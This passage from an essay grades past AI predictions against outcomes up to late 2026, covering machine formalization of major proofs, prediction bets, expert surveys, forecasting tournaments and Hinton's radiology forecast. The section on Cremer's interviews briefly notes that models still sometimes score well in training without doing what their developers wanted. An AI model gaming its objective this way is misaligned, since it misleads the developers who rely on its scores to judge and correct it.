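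Fermat's Last Theorem was much harder. Buzzard had received £1 million over five years to formalize part of the proof, assuming results from the 1980s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalized all of it. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which, so that an agent can see what to prove next. The researcher in charge gave only occasional instructions, such as to prioritize one theorem. Buzzard compiled and checked the result, and wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" from it about Fermat's theorem, which they already believed, but a lot about what machines could now formalize.

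People had to help more with formalizing the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that started in May, made slow progress and began again in September. For the second attempt, mathematicians first divided the proof into about 90 precisely stated milestones, and agents worked on them in parallel. When agents got stuck, a mathematician sometimes had to find a gap in the logic or correct a faulty statement. The team used commercially available models and spent about $25,000 on subscriptions and servers.

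The largest project so far is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians at the company directed dozens of agents, which found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious was a flawed argument for a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that the project had to take a different route there. A week later the company released a formal version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry (Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*).

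| Date | What the agents formalized | Lines of Lean | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Strong prime number theorem | About 25,000 | 3 weeks |
| March 2026 | Textbook on algebraic combinatorics | About 130,000 | 1 week |
| September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | 11 days |
| October 2026 | Poincaré conjecture | 3.2 million | Just over 2 weeks, after months of preparation |
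| October 2026 | Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 24 days |
| November 2026 | The Stacks Project | 16 million | Not stated |

Line counts exaggerate the growth, because agents write long-winded code and leave in parts they no longer need. Zhang and colleagues later cut about 400,000 lines without affecting their theorem. But nobody had come close to formalizing these proofs by hand, and smaller formalizations have become routine. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) notes that small teams now formalize theorems in much less time than they would need to understand the ordinary proofs.

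### Any proof, or every proof?

Marcus wrote of "arbitrary" proofs, so he could still object that developers chose these ones. Some fields have hardly any formal definitions to build on. Buzzard's team tried to state in Lean the main theorems of papers published since 2020 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. By August 2026 they had managed about 20% of the papers, and Xena's *The Annals Challenge* calls getting anywhere near 100% a formidable challenge. Today's agents might well fail on a paper picked at random, or succeed only at great expense.

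Completed projects also give too optimistic a picture. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with Lean code. Buzzard found about 38 cases in which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. He suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished. These were new results rather than proofs from the literature, but they suggest that a model can still find a proof before anyone has fully formalized it.

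The objection has some force, but "arbitrary" can't mean every published proof, because some published proofs are wrong. The prediction also does not require AI to work alone, so the Poincaré conjecture counts even though mathematicians helped. The developers did not pick easy targets either. Fermat's Last Theorem was the last theorem left on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges, and the Stacks Project covers a whole field, including the dull parts. No mathematician could formalize every proof they were given, so the prediction is refuted on any standard a skilled person could meet.

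The checking still has two weaknesses. By mid-November Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. If a definition is wrong, the code proves a slightly different theorem. Lean itself can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny false proof of Fermat's theorem that appeared correct in Lean until a patch fixed the bug. Running a proof through a second, separately written checker, as the Poincaré team did, makes such an error much less likely to go unnoticed.

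Formal proofs also make the code task harder to judge. Gloeckle and colleagues point out that a formalization is a software project in a special-purpose language. On that view, Claude's proof of Fermat's theorem is a program more than a thousand times as long as the one Marcus described, and Lean has checked all of it. But Marcus surely meant ordinary software, and no checker can verify that an ordinary program does what a customer had in mind.

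### Who would have won?

If Musk had accepted the bet and it were judged today, the result would depend on how strictly the judges read a few adjectives and adverbs. Marcus would win all five tasks if "arbitrary" meant every proof and the other tasks allowed no mistakes. If the tasks required only what a skilled person can do, Musk would win the proof task and probably the film and novel tasks, and those three would be enough to win the bet.

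In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three tasks. Nobody had accepted his offer, so he was free to change it, but a prediction from 2022 should be scored on its original wording. The change may make little difference, because Anthropic used a general-purpose model for Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Poincaré team used commercial models that also write software and answer questions about books.

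### The bet with Miles Brundage

In 2024 Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that AI would not surpass the smartest people by the end of 2025, and again got no answer. That December he agreed on terms for a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of that year.

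They kept the film, the novel, the code and the proofs, and dropped the kitchen because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. The other six tasks are to:

- master almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
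- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

For the books, screenplays and discoveries, AI must work with little or no human involvement.

The loser donates to a charity that the winner chooses, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage loses. Brundage would normally need to be at least 91% sure of winning to accept those odds. But both men promised to donate their own share whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity, and the odds are weaker evidence of what they believe. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that AI would pass more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030.

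The terms are better than those of 2022. A panel that both men accept will decide, and it may consult anyone it likes. A task counts if a system could do it for roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. The proof task now has a pass mark of 20 papers converted out of 20. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Davis agreed to limit the task to papers that build on existing formal libraries. Even a system that succeeds with 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds with 99% would pass 82% of the time.

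The bet is still open, with 13 months left. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. He was probably right, but AI has improved a lot since. The formalizations of 2026 make the proof task look achievable, especially as the Stacks Project has greatly enlarged the libraries that a paper may build on. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that AI can do the video game task, although commercial games are far bigger than the benchmark's. Brundage can cite the exotic spheres that OpenAI's model constructed as the Nobel-level discovery, if the judges count mathematics as science.

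The books and screenplays will be the hardest to judge, because prize juries disagree about them. If the panel rejects both, Brundage wins only if AI completes all eight other tasks, including writing 10,000 lines of "bug-free" code.

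## Surveys, interviews and forecasting tournaments

Marcus, Brooks and Chollet volunteered their predictions, and people remember the boldest ones best. Researchers can avoid this selection bias by asking a whole group the same questions and publishing all the answers. They have done this repeatedly since 2016, in interviews, surveys and forecasting tournaments. The groups nearly always underestimated progress in language and mathematics.

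### What 25 experts thought deep learning lacked

In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer of the University of Oxford interviewed 25 experts about what stood between deep learning and human-level AI. One of her questions was what deep learning would never be able to do. Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest were philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists, mathematicians and an engineer. Cremer wanted a wide range of arguments, so she did not look for a representative group or count how many people held each view. All 25 thought deep learning was useful. She finished the interviews shortly before OpenAI released GPT-3.

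The interviews produced a list of 40 limitations. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, turned these into 34 abilities with short definitions, which are easier to score. The table below treats each entry as a forecast that deep learning would still lack the ability in December 2026, although the experts were mostly describing the systems of their day.

| Verdict | Number | Abilities |
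|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 14 | Common sense, hierarchical decomposition, cross-domain generalization, variable binding, analogical reasoning, grammar, reading comprehension, mathematical reasoning, answering questions about images, positing unobservables, reinterpretation, theorising, active learning, following newly given rules |
| Partly refuted | 14 | Causal reasoning, learning how to learn, architecture search, abstract representation, disentanglement, concept formation, object permanence, uncertainty estimation, flexible memory, learning from little data, interpretability, navigating brittle environments, learning in simulation, context-sensitive decisions |
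| Held so far | 5 | Continual learning, learning from changing data, learning where data are scarce, scaling without disproportionate cost, choosing the right measure of success |
| Cannot be scored | 1 | Conscious perception |

Some of these verdicts are close calls. Common sense counts as refuted because the definition requires only background beliefs that are useful across many tasks. The car wash question shows that models do not always apply the beliefs they have, so a stricter scorer might choose "partly refuted". Interpretability counts as partly refuted because the definition includes being able to manipulate a network's inner workings, which researchers did with the Othello model but still cannot do for most of what happens inside a large model.

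The refuted entries mostly concern what a trained model can do, while those that held mostly concern how it learns. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it does not keep learning from its users. Companies work around this by storing notes from past conversations. Choosing the right measure of success also remains a problem, because models still sometimes score well in training without doing what their developers wanted.

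Like Marcus's ten concerns, the entries overlap. Cremer and Whittlestone give the example of learning abstract representations and attaching symbols to them.

They also drew a map of which abilities might unlock others, and singled out three as early warning signs: variable binding, flexible memory and positing unobservables. They expected variable binding to underpin abilities including grammar and mathematical reasoning. Language models learned variable binding, grammar and mathematical reasoning, but grammar came years before reliable mathematics, so one breakthrough does not seem to have unlocked both. They also thought that reinterpreting old data probably required flexible memory. Models can now reinterpret old data within a single conversation because they have access to its whole text, although their memory between conversations is still limited. The two of them made the map only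 as an illustration, without consulting the experts.

Cremer found that optimists and pessimists often appealed to the same five open questions.

| Topic | Open question in 2020 | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Do networks form abstract representations? | They form them well enough to write programs and proofs. |
| Generalization | Is their success on new data a reason for optimism? | Mostly yes, though training on far more varied data helped, and attackers can still make them fail. |
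| Explanatory models | Does intelligence need causal models, and can deep learning build them? | Models answer many causal questions, but the network trained on planets predicted orbits without finding Newton's law. |
| Emergence of planning | Will networks learn to plan if their environment is complex enough? | They learned to plan, largely from text and reasoning problems. |
| Intervention | Does a system have to learn by acting in the real world? | It was less necessary for language and mathematics than many people expected. Robot hands may need it. |

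The optimists among the 25 thought more data and computation, plus steady trial-and-error improvements, might be enough, while the pessimists thought essential insights were missing. The optimists were closer, although scale was not enough on its own, since developers have also added important new training methods. One pessimist had a hunch that deep learning was good only for well-defined tasks with plenty of labelled data. A few months later GPT-3, trained on unlabelled text, could attempt a new task given a handful of examples.

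One of the optimists pointed out that anyone who gives human-level AI within ten years a 0.1% chance has to be more than 99% sure that every theory on which it might happen is wrong. Yet people in the field agree that nobody knows much about the long run.

### How long Go was supposed to take

Before 2016, the board game Go was a favourite example of something computers could not do, because it has too many possible moves for a program to search far ahead by brute force. In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go, but one did so less than 19 years later.

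Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, was closer. In 2014 he guessed that a program would need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap, though he said he did not like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the same year that Go programs had been improving by about one dan (a grade of playing strength) per year, and that at this rate they would catch the world champion in about a decade.

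DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. The trend misled Bostrom because it came from programs that relied mainly on search, whereas AlphaGo combined search with deep networks trained on human games and self-play. Coulom knew as much about computer Go as anyone, but he was judging how fast the existing methods would improve.

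Optimists had been wrong about Go too. In 1997 the programmer Darren Cook bet John Tromp, a computer scientist and strong amateur player, $1,000 that a program would beat Tromp in a match by the end of 2010. Tromp won the match 4–0.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A few months after AlphaGo beat Lee, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the people they contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The table shows the year by which the typical respondent thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching each milestone.

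| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best people | About 2019 | People were still ahead |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop's staff | About 2022 | Robots could not do this by then |
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Reached for major languages by about 2023 |
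| Write simple algorithms in Python | About 2024 | Reached in 2021, on a loose reading |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Reached by early 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Driverless freight runs began on a few Texas routes in 2025 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | More than 40 years away | Largely reached in 2026 |

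The researchers were too optimistic about some tasks, including folding laundry, which requires handling objects, and playing Angry Birds, which requires predicting how a pile of blocks will fall. Their dates for writing and translation were slightly too late. Their largest errors, of 25 years or more, were about mathematics. They may have ranked tasks by how hard people find them, which would make winning the Putnam mathematics competition seem much harder than folding a shirt.

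AI Impacts, Grace's organisation, ran the survey again in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, 738 researchers replied. They predicted that AI would reach the Python milestone in about 2027, although GitHub was already selling Copilot. The wording of the question may partly explain the late date. It described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and a few examples of sorting, which is a harder task than responding to "write quicksort". Or the respondents may not have tried the latest tools, since researchers can publish in one area of AI without following the others.

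Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. This time the respondents as a group gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028, including an AI system building a payment processing site by itself. Coding agents can now do that kind of work, so the forecast date was too late by a couple of years rather than decades.

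The researchers' forecast for human-level AI also moved. In 2022 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later they moved that date to 2047. The 2023 survey also asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Their median answer was 2116, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close, but they are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same definition in different ways can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

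Respondents probably pictured different things when asked about "every task" and "every occupation." The first may suggest a list of tests, and the second a world without human nurses or judges. Whatever the reason, someone who quotes 2047 as the experts' forecast leaves out their other, very different answer. The milestones are better evidence because each describes something a person can check.

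### The MATH contest

The MATH benchmark consists of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, published it in March 2021 with colleagues including Jacob Steinhardt, a professor there. The best language models solved 6.9% of the problems. A computer science student who did not especially like mathematics solved about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist solved 90%.

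Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote that, if current trends continued, making models larger would be an impractical way to reach high accuracy on the MATH benchmark, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. They estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to reach 40%, whereas GPT-3 has fewer than 10¹².

That August, Steinhardt paid for a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the next four years. The first results came in at the end of June 2022.

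| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying small photographs that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters did not expect MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how high that forecast seemed when he saw it in 2021, and was not sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50% by 2025. A model reached 50% within a year, but progress on the altered photographs was slower than the forecasters expected.

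The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model. Google made it by further training PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, and for the record score it tried each problem many times and gave its most common answer. PaLM scored 8.8% without the extra training. A version of Minerva with 8 billion weights scored 14.1% with one attempt per problem, so the extra training mattered more than a nearly seventyfold difference in size.

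So Hendrycks and colleagues were right about scaling. Adding parameters alone did very little to raise MATH scores, and their claim has held so far. But a reader could easily have concluded from the paper that good scores were a long way off. Minerva's additions were all fairly simple, and they took Google about 16 months from the paper's publication. A correct claim that current methods will not be enough is weak evidence about when good scores will come, because someone may be about to change the methods.

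### The tournament of 2022

The largest test of forecasters from this period is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants predicted risks from AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war, and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts in one of these fields. The others were superforecasters, most of whom had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of an earlier tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

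The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about benchmarks, including QuALITY, which tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages. The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
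| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The two scores look similar because the Brier score for a single question can't go above 1. Yet the experts gave the gold medal nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to prepare for it.

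Hardly anyone else had expected an AI to win gold at the International Math Olympiad either. Around the end of 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years about the future of AI, estimated the chance of this happening by the end of 2025. Christiano said about 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Later forecasts were much more accurate. After OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, traders in the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 45%.

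Even good forecasters are sometimes surprised, so one miss would prove little. But if a group forecasts well, results should exceed its expectations only about half the time. Here all four did, by a wide margin. Since all four depend on how fast language models improve, the participants may have made one large mistake rather than four. It is still striking that in 2022 they underestimated progress on MATH even though Minerva's score came out during the tournament's first month.

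Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them less accurate about AI but more accurate about climate technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the climate experts expected $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was about 0.01 million.

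Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it did not clearly beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly. A formula that predicts more of the same gets these right, but a person who thinks hard about each question finds reasons to expect something unusual.

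So the result doesn't show that the future of AI was easy to predict by extending a graph. A method that assumes no change would have failed on all four AI questions. Extrapolation also depends on choosing the right graph. In 2021, extrapolating MATH scores against model size gave a figure of 10³⁵ weights, and extrapolating the strength of Go programs gave a date of about 2024.

### A panel asked about the hardest problems in mathematics

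In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey of better-known experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a group of 339, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

One question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median estimates for three dates. Each forecast can be scored because OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and the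 Riemann hypothesis was proved that November.

| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a problem by | Median expert forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 |

(The official answer may take longer, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution's publication before it awards a prize.)

Forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts pointed to the Olympiad gold medals and to a report that Google DeepMind was close to solving Navier–Stokes. They also noted that mathematics has clear structure and that anyone can check an answer. Those with low forecasts replied that an Olympiad problem takes an afternoon and uses known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Many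 of them doubted that language models could ever make the necessary conceptual breakthroughs, and some thought this would require an entirely new architecture.

Many of those who gave low forecasts also mentioned the base rate of one solution in 25 years. If solutions continued at random at that rate, there would be about a 9% chance of another by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' median probabilities that AI would help solve one of these problems were almost the same as the 2027 and 2030 figures, which are for a solution by anyone. A base rate is a sensible starting point, but this one came from a period when no machine could do research mathematics.

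Other groups' forecasts were no more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the panel, was more optimistic than most of its members and had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035, although that question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

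The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student several days. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by 2030. According to Todd, AI was solving 94% by September 2026.

### The panel's dates for human-level AI

In April and May 2026 the panel made its first forecasts of artificial general intelligence under a demanding definition. A commercially available system would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks that do not require a body, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median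 date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. With that chance included, the experts' forecast implies only about a 40% chance that it happens by 2050, rising to 50% in the late 2050s.

The same survey also asked for a much shorter-term forecast, of the longest software tasks that AI models could complete 80% of the time. The evaluator METR tracks this, measuring a task's length by the time a skilled human would need. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, eight months later. Within three weeks of the survey's opening, and before it closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, doubling the record.

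The panel's near-term misses are a reason to move its date of 2050 earlier, but they do not show how much earlier. The definition behind that date covers every occupation, including many in which answers are harder to check than in mathematics or programming. Evidence from other forecasters also suggests that short-term accuracy is a poor guide to who will be right in the long run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on questions about 2025. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on the 38 questions was unrelated to how dangerous people thought AI would be by 2100.

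### What the better forecasters did

Armstrong and colleagues' 2014 review of AI predictions drew on research showing that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break them into parts and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters have all these advantages, but people predicting human-level AI have almost none and may wait decades for feedback. Armstrong and colleagues also note that simple models often beat experts' unaided judgement, as they did in the 2022 tournament. Twelve years after the review, Sarma and colleagues still found that the field had too few settled forecasts to measure anyone's calibration well.

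In 2022, Luu reviewed the methods and results of well-known futurists. Those with the worst records tended to apply one big idea to everything. Kurzweil, for instance, extended exponential growth from computer chips to most of human life. Those who did better usually knew a field in detail, made predictions only about it, and examined why earlier predictions had failed.

The domain experts probably beat the superforecasters on AI in 2022 because they knew the field in detail. But Coulom's estimate for Go shows the limits of that knowledge. Specialists know exactly why the current method is stuck, but they may not learn about the next one any earlier than other people.

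Todd did what Luu recommends and looked for the causes of his own misses. He had forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it passed that figure a year early. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had not known whether this would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He had also underrated what steady growth on a logarithmic scale means. If a score doubles in some period, going from 2% to 4%, the next period may take it from 4% to 8% and the one after that to 16%. A reader who expects another two points each time will be only slightly wrong at first and then very wrong. (The doubling has to stop somewhere, since no score can pass 100%.)

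*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that some people earned a reputation for predicting AI largely by taking such graphs seriously, even when the result sounded like science fiction. Their forecasts about politics and culture were much worse, because they had no comparable graph to extend. The economy has changed more slowly than the benchmarks. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and by his account they were right.

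## The record of optimistic predictions from the same years

Researchers and forecasters who took part in surveys and tournaments mostly underestimated how well AI would do in language and mathematics. But the best-known optimists of the same years promised changes in driving and hospital care that came late or not at all.

We can score optimistic predictions the way we score Brooks's deadlines, so a prediction that came true after its deadline still counts as refuted. If a prediction says only "soon", without a date, no failure so far can refute it, just as no failure so far can confirm a prediction of "never".

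Several websites now collect failed AI predictions, and they appear to list far more by optimists than by skeptics. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes 44 statements made since 1950, of which only two were too pessimistic. This is weak evidence that optimists are less reliable, because the list includes only statements with deadlines, which excludes every claim that deep learning will never do something. One of the two pessimistic entries is also wrong, because Brooks didn't predict that the deep learning era would end by 2020, only that the popular press would say so.

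### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," as The New Republic quotes him. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, found the argument compelling, and neither of the two other leading AI researchers on stage objected. Gans now separates Hinton's prediction, which was about his own field, from his advice, which depended on much that Hinton did not know.

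The prediction did fairly well. In 2017 a network called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Later studies often report the AUC, the chance that a system gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system has an AUC of 1. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI had an AUC of 0.87 on mammograms and radiologists had 0.81.

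That comparison came from reader studies, in which radiologists read a set of images for research. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made on real screening patients, the two did about equally well. Radiologists may behave differently in a study. Mousa describes a study of 27 radiologists that found almost no relation between their accuracy on the test set and their accuracy on patients. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* puts the average AUC of AI working alone at about 0.89, but results vary from place to place, and a new screening programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96.

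Until recently, most of these systems looked for one condition in one type of scan, so a hospital would have needed dozens of them to cover a radiologist's daily work. *RADAR*, a model that Alibaba's research academy and a Chinese hospital published in September 2026, covers 146 findings in 18 parts of the abdomen. It learned from more than 400,000 CT scans and doctors' reports on them, without hand-marked images. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), reports that 26 radiologists and the model judged scans from the same 300 patients, and that only three radiologists, all senior, outperformed the model, and only slightly. The test did not include the medical histories and laboratory results that radiologists normally use.

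The best evidence from ordinary practice is a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI determined whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with the same rate of correct all-clears. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. The trial shows that AI improves screening, but not that it could screen alone, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

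Hinton's prediction about radiology has been partly refuted. Networks beat most radiologists on some kinds of scan within the five years he gave and on many more within ten, but no system can yet read every kind of scan a hospital might send it.

### More radiologists than before

The advice assumed that demand for radiologists would collapse, but it has not. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology. The average radiologist earned $520,000 according to Mousa, 48% more than ten years earlier, or $571,000 according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The Mayo Clinic, which uses a great deal of AI, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400 (the count is from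 Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*).

Some reports make the shortage seem like stronger evidence than it is. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports a shortage of about 600 imaging staff in the San Francisco Bay Area. But those staff are the technologists who operate the scanners, and Hinton's prediction was about the doctors who interpret the results.

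Mousa gives three reasons why better software did not reduce the number of jobs:

- A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital other than the one that supplied its training data.
- American regulators demand much more evidence for software that works without a doctor, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover it.
- Reading scans took up only 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. They spent the rest supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors.

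The last figure is old and comes from hospital staff, and one of Mousa's readers pointed out that many radiologists now work from home and mostly read scans. A fourth reason, that faster work can increase demand, may matter more. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists got much faster, by 98% for CT scans at one hospital in Vancouver. Radiologists didn't lose jobs as a result, because doctors ordered more scans once the results came back sooner. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%.

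Most of this information was already available to Hinton in 2016, as was the record of an earlier generation of software for reading mammograms. That software did well in trials, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of American mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted it performed 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer.

In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and two other economists, who had looked into what radiologists do, listed five jobs that would remain for people who work with medical images, such as choosing which image to take and overruling the software. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, replied to Hinton at around the same time that AI would not replace radiologists, but that radiologists who used AI would replace those who didn't. He still says so in *Knowable Magazine*. AI has not replaced radiologists so far.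 There is little sign that those who use it are replacing those who don't, since only about half of American radiologists use AI and hospitals are desperate to hire the others too.

In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had thought too narrowly about image analysis and had been wrong about the speed, though not the direction (The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*). He may yet prove right about the direction. Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that Vara gained European approval in September 2026 for software that can report a normal mammogram without a radiologist looking at it. The head of New York's public hospitals says he could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI now, a claim that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes. Even if the hospital head is right,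 Hinton's advice was bad, because a student who entered an American medical school in 2016 would have finished training as a radiologist in about 2025, in the middle of a shortage.

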